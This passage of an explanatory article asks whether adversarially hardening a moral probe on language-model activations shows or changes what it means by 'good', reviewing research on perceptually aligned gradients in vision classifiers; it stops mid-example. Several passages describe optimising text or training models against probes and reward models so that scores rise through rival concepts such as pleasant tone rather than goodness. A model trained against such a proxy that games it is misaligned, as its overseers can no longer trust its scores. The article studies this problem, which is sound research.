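# Adversarially Trained Moral Probes: Does Hardening a Probe Show, or Change, What It Means by "Good"?

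## What is a moral probe, and what could optimising against it show?

A moral probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activity as input and scores how good or bad the act described in a text is. Researchers train probes to find out what information a network carries about a subject, and lately also to steer a network or reward it during training. All of these uses depend on what the score measures. A probe can separate good deeds from bad ones almost without error and still be responding to something that accompanies goodness, such as a pleasant tone. Researchers can check for this by optimising against the probe, which means searching for whatever raises the score most, and then asking whether people would call the result good.

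### From a sentence to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer every token has a list of numbers attached to it, its activations. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the list has 2,048 entries and the stack has 16 layers. To represent a whole sentence, researchers take the list at the last token or average the lists over all tokens. Call the result $h$. A linear probe then computes

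$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds $b$. A score above zero counts as "good", and the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ turns the score into a probability. The network itself stays frozen while the probe trains: only $w$ and $b$ change, until sentences with the label "good" get high probabilities and the rest get low ones. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a sentence lies.

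The labels have to come from people. One widely known source is the ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. The commonsense part suits a moral probe best. Each item is a first-person account, and the label records whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. Paid workers wrote about 10,000 short items, pairing a clearly wrong act with one that is not clearly wrong. Other workers relabelled the items, and the team removed those with low agreement. About 11,000 longer items come from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The team kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The researchers avoided divisive subjects such as capital punishment and assumed ordinary circumstances,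 so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have good reason to do it.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained whole language models on these labels. To make a probe from the same data, one runs each item through a frozen network, stores $h$, and fits $w$ and $b$. The opposite of "wrong" in this data is "not clearly wrong", which covers both eating lunch and rescuing a child, so the actions such a probe places furthest from "wrong" need not be admirable. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) used a sharper contrast, subtracting the average activations for 48 sentences about morally bad actions from the average for 48 about morally good ones. The resulting direction lined up with human ratings of 464 other moral scenarios.

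### Moral directions inside a model

A network might represent morality along one direction or several. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six linear probes at every layer of OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, and repeated the main measurements on the larger OLMo-2 7B. OLMoE-1B-7B sends each token through a few of its 64 sub-networks. Each probe covers one category from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgement to concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The data consist of 240 sentence pairs, 40 per category, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, syntax and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated candidate pairs from hand-written examples, and automatic filters removed the poor ones.

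All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, but this is weak evidence because each test set held only 16 sentences, and a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. The angles between the six probes' directions are more informative. Reblitz-Richardson measured them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a middle layer of the smallest model, the moral probes averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral probes built in the same way for properties such as sentiment, tense and grammaticality. The moral categories thus have distinct directions that share a component, and the other two models show much the same pattern.

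It is less clear what the shared part is. These probes separate moral text from neutral text, so a high score means that a sentence is about morality, whether or not the act in it is good. Moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged. The obvious control for emotion would be to pair emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson names that control but did not run it, and so claims only that the shared part is specific to morality relative to the six properties tested.

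### Why high accuracy does not settle what a probe tracks

The same doubt applies to probes that do separate good from bad. Donating a kidney to a stranger is good, but it is also legal, admired and described in warm words. Selling fake cancer drugs is none of these things. Pleasant tone, social approval and legality are rival concepts, meaning properties that usually accompany goodness and that a moral probe may track instead. If tone and goodness agree in 95% of training sentences, a probe that tracks only tone will be right 95% of the time, both on those sentences and on test sentences from the same source.

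ETHICS contains traces of all three rivals. Approval is the hardest to remove, because the labels record what workers and Reddit voters approve of. Indian annotators agreed with 93.9% of the commonsense test labels, which suggests a modest cultural tilt. On tone, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the commonsense task as a difficult form of sentiment prediction, and the well-being labels rank scenarios by how pleasant they are for the person involved. After training on those rankings, RoBERTa-large gave "My cup is half full" a value of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a value of −1.7. It also valued winning $100,000 at 15.2 and winning $101,101 at only 11.5. On legality, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the law may permit killing a child who scouts for an enemy force, and that this does not make it right.

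A harder test set exposes some of the shortcuts. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered one version of their test data to reduce spurious cues. On commonsense morality, RoBERTa-large fell from 90.4% to 63.4%, and the smaller BERT-base fell from 86.5% to 48.7%, slightly below chance. The filter selects for difficulty, so some drop was inevitable, but BERT-base's fall to chance level means that much of its original accuracy came from patterns that didn't hold in the filtered examples.

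Probing research has controls that help to establish that information is present in the activations, but they cannot distinguish between two properties that are both present and agree on nearly every example. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with arbitrary labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising. One probe scored 97.3% at identifying parts of speech and 92.8% on the arbitrary task, so the first figure alone was weak evidence that the network represents grammar. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews this work and notes that linear probes tend to show a wider gap between the two scores than non-linear ones, which is one reason to prefer them. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect leaked test questions, also compares its probes with the best classifier it can build from surface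 differences alone.

The training data also constrain a probe's weights only loosely. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's probes has 2,049 parameters but only 64 training sentences, so many different directions separate the classes perfectly. Reblitz-Richardson also computed a direction for each moral category by subtracting averages, as Cho and colleagues did. The two methods gave directions roughly 45 degrees apart, yet both ranked the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 90% of pairs on average, even in longer narrative texts unlike the training data. Directions that far apart can agree on ordinary sentences but lead to quite different results when someone optimises far along them.

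One remedy is to write test sentences that vary moral goodness separately from the properties a probe might confuse with it. Cho and colleagues did this for grammar and price, and the moral direction performed well. At the layer of Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, where moral and grammatical scores overlapped most, a sentence's moral content determined its moral score, and grammatical errors made no significant difference. Moral content did affect the model's grammar ratings, however. When asked to rate grammar from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. Cho and colleagues also wrote sentences that differ in morality but not in pleasantness. In one, a stallholder who has sold almost nothing all morning runs after an old man to return an overpayment. In another, a stallholder who has sold out by noon keeps the overpayment.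 A language model rated the two equal in emotional tone but very different in morality.

Such test sets work for the rivals that somebody has thought of. Optimisation can turn up the others.

### Three ways to optimise against a probe

When goodness and tone vary together, a probe for one looks like a probe for the other. Optimising text to score highly on the probe can separate them, because nothing in the process keeps them correlated. With enough optimisation, a tone probe should give its highest scores to cheerful text on any subject, including fraud, and an approval probe should give them to whatever people applaud. A probe that tracks goodness should also give high scores to help that is unpleasant, unpopular or unseen. The highest scores might instead go to text that contains nothing people recognise.

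The most direct method is to search for an input. The network and the probe stay fixed, and an algorithm changes the words. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, start from 12 random tokens, use gradients to find promising replacements, swap tokens one at a time and keep the best results. Their method works for a single neuron or for any direction in activation space, and hence for a probe. It maximises

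$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the score of text $t$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and the sum measures how improbable each next token is under a language model $m$. $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises unnatural text. At $\lambda = 0$ the search yields gibberish, because fluent sentences are a tiny fraction of all token sequences. One run searched for text that would lead the model Pythia-12B to predict "dog" as the next word. As the preference for "dog" grew from −1.58 to 4.62, the text's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural it is, rose from 72 to nearly 19,000.

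The search can still reveal something that a dataset would not. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to "for example" and "i.e.", and found that "i.e. for example", which hardly anyone writes, activates it more strongly than either phrase alone. This suggests that the neuron adds up separate cues, and a moral probe might add up kind words in the same way.

A second method changes the activations directly, rather than through the text, by pushing them along $w$. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is $w$ scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The score then rises by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of $w$. If a sentence scores −1 and $w$ has length 2, reaching a probability of 0.9 (a score of about 2.2) takes $\alpha = 1.6$. Because this method can reach any score without a search, a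 high score is not evidence of anything, and one has to look at what the model writes after the push. Reblitz-Richardson tried this with the moral directions and found that the text shifted further toward the chosen category as $\alpha$ grew from 1 to 20. The result is preliminary, because the largest effects came at strengths that push activations outside their normal range and the study did not compare the moral directions with random ones.

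The third method trains a model to write text that scores well. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to encourage factually correct claims. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the probabilities from a frozen probe as the reward, after fitting the probe to 450 responses and tuning it on 50 more. The labels cost about $2.43 in total, so the practice is likely to spread. This kind of optimisation changes how the model writes, so a gap between the probe's concept and the intended one can show up in everything the model produces. Reward models, the learned scorers that companies use to train chatbots, come under the same pressure.

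Of the three, searching for an input bears most directly on meaning, since it ends in a text that people can read and judge.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An optimiser follows any pattern that raises the score, including ones no person would notice. An adversarial example exploits such a pattern through a small edit to the input that changes the model's answer without changing the correct answer. For a moral probe, this might be a sentence about theft that scores as good after one word is replaced with a synonym. If optimised text consists mostly of such tricks, we can learn little from it about whether the probe tracks goodness or a rival concept.

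Adversarial training tries to remove the tricks by training on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state an aim that, for a training set of $N$ examples, comes to

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

For one example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the inner part searches for the change $\delta$ that makes the model's error $L$ as large as possible. In practice, an algorithm takes repeated steps that increase the error, and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. The outer part adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this worst-case error small on average over all the examples. For a hardened probe, $\theta$ may be just $w$ and $b$, or it may also include the parameters of the network beneath. The resulting protection is partial. On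 CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attack.

The perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ and the label $y_i$ both depend on human judgement. The set lists the changes that the attacker may make, which for images is typically a small limit on how much each pixel can change. The label stays the same whatever $\delta$ is, so whoever chooses $\mathcal{S}$ decides which differences must not change the label. With photographs that is usually safe, because a faint change of colour does not turn a dog into a cat. But a few words can change a moral label. Hendrycks and colleagues note that it is usually acceptable to take a penny lying in the street, but not to take cash from a wallet lying there. They built many of their examples from near-identical sentences with opposite labels. A perturbation set that allowed such edits would train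 the probe to ignore the details that make an act wrong.

In vision, adversarial training makes this kind of search produce recognisable objects instead of noise. No published study appears to have run the whole experiment on a moral probe, so we do not yet know whether hardening would make the optimised results recognisably good, or whether it would change the concept the probe picks out. Even if the results were recognisably good, the concept might have changed. Hardening might remove fragile patterns and leave a concept of goodness that the probe was already partly using. It might equally push the probe toward whichever rival concept best survives the attacker's changes. Pleasant tone is one candidate, because it survives a lot of rewording. The optimised text could then read beautifully and accurately reflect what the hardened probe responds to, but we would learn little from it about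 the original probe.

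## What happens to a vision classifier's gradients when it is adversarially trained, and why?

An input gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises a classifier's score fastest. For an image, it contains one number for every colour value of every pixel, so researchers can display it as a picture. They can also repeatedly change the image in the gradient's direction and look at the result. Both look like static with an ordinary classifier, but with an adversarially trained one, the gradient traces edges and outlines, and following it produces an image that people recognise as the target class. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Whether a hardened moral probe would behave the same way depends on why this happens, and the explanations so far are partial.

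### The first results

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported the finding in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They trained networks with and without an adversary on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), and animal photographs from the large ImageNet collection, grouped into a few broad classes. They limited either how much the adversary could change any single colour value or the total distance between the old and new image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, the limit per colour value was 4/255 of its range on CIFAR-10, and the distance limit was 1 for the animal photographs.

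Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradients with only rescaling and clipping. The ordinary networks' gradients had no visible pattern, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people would consider relevant. The researchers then started from a test photograph and followed the gradient to a distance of 40. The ordinary networks gave noisy versions of the photograph, but the adversarially trained ones gave images that often looked like a different animal, even though their training had covered only distances up to 1. Tsipras and colleagues point out that nobody could train against changes as large as 40, because they really do alter the class.

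### From a start image to the target class

A year later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned this observation into a way of making pictures. Their classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, which they trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes against changes of up to distance 3. To make a picture of a snow leopard, for example, the procedure is:

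1. Draw a start image $x_0$ at random from a normal distribution with the same average and covariance as the snow leopard photographs. This gives a coarse pattern in typical colours.
2. Run the image through the classifier and compute the loss $L$, which is small when the classifier gives "snow leopard" a high probability.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for all 150,528 colour values of the image.
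4. Move the image a distance of 1 in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.
5. If the image is now more than 40 away from $x_0$, pull it straight back until the distance is 40.
6. Repeat from step 2, for 60 rounds in total.

Each round computes

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(x_k - \frac{\nabla_x L(x_k)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_k)\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the pull-back in step 5. If the change is spread evenly over the image, a distance of 40 alters each colour value by about 10% of its range. The training limit of 3 comes to less than 1%.

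The start image already contains the colours of the class, so the gradient does not have to supply everything. It still supplies a lot, since the same method also turned hand-drawn sketches into realistic-looking animals. The classifier labelled only 45% of ImageNet images correctly, so recognisable results do not require high accuracy. Failures included a classifier that associated horses with blue sky.

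Santurkar and colleagues measured image quality in two ways, with conflicting results. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently and the images are varied. The optimised images scored 259, ahead of the 233 of BigGAN, then the leading image generator. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The optimised images scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the Inception Score was inflated because the images are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too and so make the second classifier overconfident. If a second language model were used to judge text optimised against a moral probe, its scores could be inflated for the same reason.

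### Other routes to robustness

These results left open whether the effect came from adversarial training in particular or from robustness in general. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, a method that makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the input:

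$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x+\varepsilon)]$$

Here $f$ is a network trained on noisy images, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Kaur and colleagues' main experiments involved no adversary. Using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$, they estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies and searched up to a distance of 40. The images again resembled the target class. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the search tended to scatter parts of the target object across the picture, while at $\sigma = 1$ it tended to produce one coherent object. Even the better images could lack overall structure. For example, a synthesised solar dish came out as several overlapping dishes. They judged all of these results by eye.

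A classifier needs very little robustness for its gradients to align with human perception. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with different limits on how much each colour value could change, then attacked them.

| Cap during training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack at 4/255 | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
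|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

The network trained at 1/255 is hardly robust and loses no accuracy, but its gradients already align with the image. When Aggarwal and colleagues perturbed images much more, by 32/255, the changes made using adversarially trained networks turned a cat into a dog and a truck into a car, while those made using the ordinary network added only noise. Training against weak attacks also improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. A network trained on photographs of house numbers classified 54% of handwritten digits correctly after ordinary training, 76% after training at 1/255 and 69% after training at 8/255. This suggests trying weak attacks first when hardening a probe, since they may bring most of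 the benefit with little loss of accuracy.

These early experiments used networks that are small by current standards. A later study brought in a larger and more modern design. In 2024 Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, did without attacks and penalised the size of the gradient on ordinary images. The reasoning is simple. If an attacker may change each colour value by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest increase in loss it can achieve is roughly

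$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\; \nabla_x L\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Shrinking that sum therefore limits the attacker, as long as the loss is close to a straight line over such small distances. In keeping with this, the penalty worked well only in networks built from smooth functions.

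On ImageNet, a Swin Transformer trained with the penalty kept 51.6% accuracy under a standard set of attacks at 4/255, compared with 56.1% after adversarial training and zero after ordinary training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 77.8%, about the same as the 77.2% after adversarial training, and each training step took 63% as long as an adversarial training step. The gradients looked like outlines of the input image. This is a weaker sense of alignment than in the earlier studies, because a gradient can trace the outline of a dog even if using it to change the image toward "cat" produces nothing recognisable. For a moral probe, a gradient of this kind would pick out the morally relevant words in a sentence, but following it would not necessarily produce new sentences about good deeds.

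### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The first explanation is that adversarial training changes which features a classifier relies on. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a toy problem in which each example is labeled +1 or −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time. Many other features each lean only slightly toward the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on the average. An attacker who can shift every feature by twice its lean makes them all lean toward the wrong label, and accuracy drops below 1%. The same shift barely affects the 95% feature, whose values are far apart, so an adversarially trained classifier relies on that feature alone. In this problem, a classifier must give up some accuracy on normal data to resist the attack, because any classifier that is right 99% of the time on normal data can be right at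 most 19% of the time under attack. A moral probe that adds up kind words would resemble the ordinary classifier.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the idea general. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

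$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if some correlation remains after the attacker has made the worst change in the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test, because the attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, since both reduce the loss. The definition depends on $\mathcal{S}$, so the same pattern can be robust against one attacker and non-robust against another.

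Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain non-robust features. They took each training image, picked a target class at random and altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the target class, so a photograph that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these altered images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

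The new classifier scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and normal training gave 95.3%. On the grouped ImageNet photographs it scored 87.9%, against 96.6% for normal training. A little of this accuracy might come from robust features that the alterations had also shifted, so a second version of the experiment gave every image of a class the same wrong label. If every dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs visibly look like will wrongly call dogs cats in the test. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet, so the slight alterations must have contained patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see.

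On this account, an ordinary classifier's gradient looks like noise because it points largely along patterns that are predictive but invisible to us. Adversarial training stops the classifier from relying on these patterns, leaving the visible ones. Ilyas and colleagues call the invisible patterns non-robust features, and conclude that no explanation of a model that uses them can be both faithful and meaningful to people. If text optimised against an ordinary moral probe is gibberish, the gibberish may accurately reflect what the probe uses.

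A simple case shows how the direction of the gradient changes. Suppose two classes form clouds of points with averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. The best ordinary classifier is linear, with its gradient along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Dividing by $\Sigma$ gives great weight to directions in which the points hardly spread, even if the classes differ little there. Ilyas and colleagues show that adversarial training replaces $\Sigma$ with

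$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the attacker becomes stronger. Take $\mu = (1,\ 0.1)$ with variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary gradient is proportional to $(1,\ 10)$, which is 79 degrees away from the line joining the two averages. With $\lambda = 1$ the robust gradient is proportional to $(0.38,\ 0.09)$, about 8 degrees away. Following the ordinary gradient mostly changes something the classes barely differ in, whereas following the robust one moves a point almost directly toward the typical member of the other class.

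Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and traces them to blind spots in one model's weights. A probe loses nothing it had learned about the data when hardening removes a bug, but removing a non-robust feature takes away evidence the probe was using and may change which concept it picks out.

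### Changes that leave the data manifold

Another explanation concerns the shape of the data. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural photographs occupy a thin, curved surface among them, called the data manifold. From any photograph, a few directions lead along this surface to other plausible photographs, and the rest lead off it. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argue in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that gradients align when a classifier is much less sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it.

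Part of the argument is pure geometry. Split the gradient $g$ into a part along the manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ pointing away from it. For a small change $u$, the classifier's output changes by about $g\cdot u$. If $u$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change in output is $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, and the off-manifold part of the noise accounts for $\sigma^2\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2$ of it. Then

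$$\frac{\text{sensitivity to off-manifold noise}}{\text{sensitivity to all noise}} = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

A classifier therefore ignores off-manifold noise if and only if its gradient lies along the manifold. Following such a gradient leads from one plausible image toward another.

Srinivas and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reduces off-manifold sensitivity in particular because the classifier must still learn its ordinary task. The geometry does not explain this, since the attacker may push in any direction. To tell cats from dogs, a classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold, which conflicts with the pressure to become less sensitive. There is no training data off the manifold, so the classifier can lose sensitivity there without this conflict. Srinivas and colleagues rely on experiments for this step and do not have a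 rigorous proof.

In the main experiment, they used several methods to train ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to increasing levels of robustness. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate which directions lie along the manifold. At first, more robust training reduced only the networks' sensitivity off the manifold. Beyond a certain point, it also reduced their sensitivity along the manifold, and their accuracy fell steeply. To measure alignment, they compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns which changes make an image more natural. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at a moderate level and then declined. This fits the success of weak adversarial training and suggests that a hardened probe could also be too robust to give readable results.

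The theory also specifies which part of the manifold matters. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of an image the signal and the rest the distractor. If a dataset shows birds against every kind of background, for example, the background is a distractor because it doesn't help identify the species. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier changes only the signal. In a version of MNIST with the letter "A" added as a distractor, the adversarially trained network was relatively much less sensitive to noise on the letter than the ordinary one.

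A "distractor" here must be statistically independent of the label. Pleasant tone usually accompanies goodness, so it may count as part of the signal, and following even a perfectly aligned gradient could make a sentence more pleasant as well as more moral. The off-manifold account therefore gives a reason to expect optimised inputs to resemble the training data, but no reason to expect them to isolate the intended concept.

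### The same predictions with different gradients

All of this assumes that a gradient reveals something about how the classifier decides. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that this assumption can fail. A classifier with several classes first computes a raw score, or logit, $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

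$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score doesn't change the probabilities or the accuracy, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. But it changes the gradient of each score by $\nabla g(x)$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, one could choose it to make the gradients for every class look like an unrelated image, such as a teapot.

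This trick does not change the gradient of the loss, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. Adding a ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, however, changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but changes its gradient by an amount that grows with $m$, so a tiny, rapid ripple can dominate the gradient while barely changing the predictions. A penalty on gradient size discourages such ripples, which may be one reason the penalty gives clean gradients.

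The two tricks affect the studies above differently. Santurkar and colleagues followed the gradient of the loss, while Kaur and colleagues followed the gradient of the target's raw score because it gave more convincing pictures. Kaur and colleagues' images may therefore partly reflect a function that has no effect on the classifier's decisions. The first trick doesn't work on a moral probe with a single good-or-bad score, because the probe's probability determines its score exactly, but a ripple could still distort its gradient.

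If accuracy does not determine the gradients, something else must explain why they often look orderly. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the raw scores also act as a hidden model of what each class looks like, and that gradients look sensible when this hidden model matches the real images. If so, searching for the image that scores highest for a class in effect finds the hidden model's most typical example of that class. To test this, they trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and optimised images to score highly on each network. They then checked whether a separately trained classifier could recognise the results.

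| Training | Accuracy on real images | Optimised images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Hidden model pushed toward the data | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Hidden model pushed away from the data | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The last network classified real images better than the third one, but its optimised images were by far the least recognisable. Noise in optimised images is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned the wrong thing, because much of it may come from parts of the scoring function that hardly affect the classifier's answers on real inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using the gradients of raw scores to interpret ordinary classifiers. Anyone interpreting gradients would be safer checking whether a pattern in the gradient also changes the classifier's predicted probabilities.

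### Training for aligned gradients

If robust classifiers have aligned gradients, one can also ask whether classifiers with aligned gradients are robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained for alignment directly, without showing the classifier a single attacked image. They added a term to the loss that is small when the input gradient for each class points the same way as a target direction. The best target directions came from a diffusion model, which can estimate how to make an image more natural, $\nabla_x\log p(x)$, and how to make it a more natural example of class $y$, $\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)$. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the direction that makes the image more typical of the class in particular:

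$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x\log p(x\mid y) - \nabla_x\log p(x)$$

They then compared these classifiers with ordinary ones and with classifiers adversarially trained against changes of up to distance 0.5. STL is a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images, and a vision transformer is a network design that usually needs a lot of data.

| Network and data | Test | Ordinary | Aligned gradients | Adversarial training |
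|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Normal images | 93.6% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| | Attack at distance 0.5 | 0.0% | 55.4% | 60.8% |
| | Attack at distance 1 | 0.0% | 30.4% | 18.8% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Normal images | 80.5% | 85.8% | 72.8% |
| | Attack at distance 0.5 | 0.9% | 61.0% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-18, STL | Normal images | 82.6% | 74.8% | 55.0% |
| | Attack at distance 0.5 | 0.0% | 66.0% | 46.0% |

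Training for alignment made classifiers robust in every case, and it beat adversarial training when data were scarce or the attack was stronger than expected. Even when Ganz and colleagues used a crude target, pointing each gradient toward the average image of the class, the ResNet-18 kept 47.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack at distance 0.5. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later found a similar effect on the full ImageNet dataset, where making gradients concentrate on the edges in an image increased robustness considerably without penalizing gradient size.

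So the link runs in both directions, which is a problem for using recognisable results as a test. If a classifier's gradients are trained to point toward pictures of dogs, optimising an image against it will produce dogs because its trainers supplied that target. Likewise, if researchers trained a moral probe's gradients to point toward sentences that people had already approved, the optimised text would mainly reflect those sentences. Adversarial training supplies no such target, although people still use their judgement to choose the perturbation set.

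### Robust networks as a measure of similarity

By 2026, researchers were also using robust networks to help explain other classifiers. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, generate counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to differ for a classifier to change its answer. But searching for a small change that alters the answer can also produce an adversarial example. Which of the two the search finds depends on how it measures "small", and distance in pixel values favours faint noise.

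Zaher and colleagues therefore measure distance inside a robust network. They build a path of images $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$ using StyleGAN, an image generator, starting from the original picture and ending at an example of the target class. They then adjust the path to minimise

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_{k}\frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\lVert h_k(x_{i+1}) - h_k(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where $h_k(x)$ stands for the robust network's activations at layer $k$, $w_k$ keeps large layers from dominating, and $\delta t = 1/T$. Minimising $E$ favours a path whose images change gradually in ways the robust network registers, instead of jumping or drifting into noise. In a second stage the endpoint can move as well. The search pulls it back toward the original picture while requiring the classifier under study to keep giving the target answer. In experiments on three image datasets, this method outperformed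 earlier ones that measured distance in pixels or in the features of an ordinary network.

The classifier here has no special training. Its explanations become readable because a second, robust network rules out the unreadable ones, and because the generator makes only plausible images. Someone could try the same approach with a moral probe, leaving the probe as it is and hardening only the measure of distance. This would avoid changing the probe's concept, although the resulting text would partly reflect what counts as natural for the robust network and the generator.

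## Does a recognisable image show that the classifier has the human concept?

Suppose a search for the image that maximises a hardened classifier's "dog" score produces a picture that everyone recognises as a dog. The picture belongs both to the set of images that fall under the human concept and to the set that the classifier labels "dog", but those sets could differ almost everywhere else. The classifier may also label static or an empty kennel "dog", and it may miss most poodles. To find out, researchers have to test the classifier on more than its highest-scoring image.

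### What a maximum leaves open

A small example shows how little the highest point can reveal. Let every text have a goodness $g$ and a pleasantness $t$, both between 0 and 1, and compare two linear probes:

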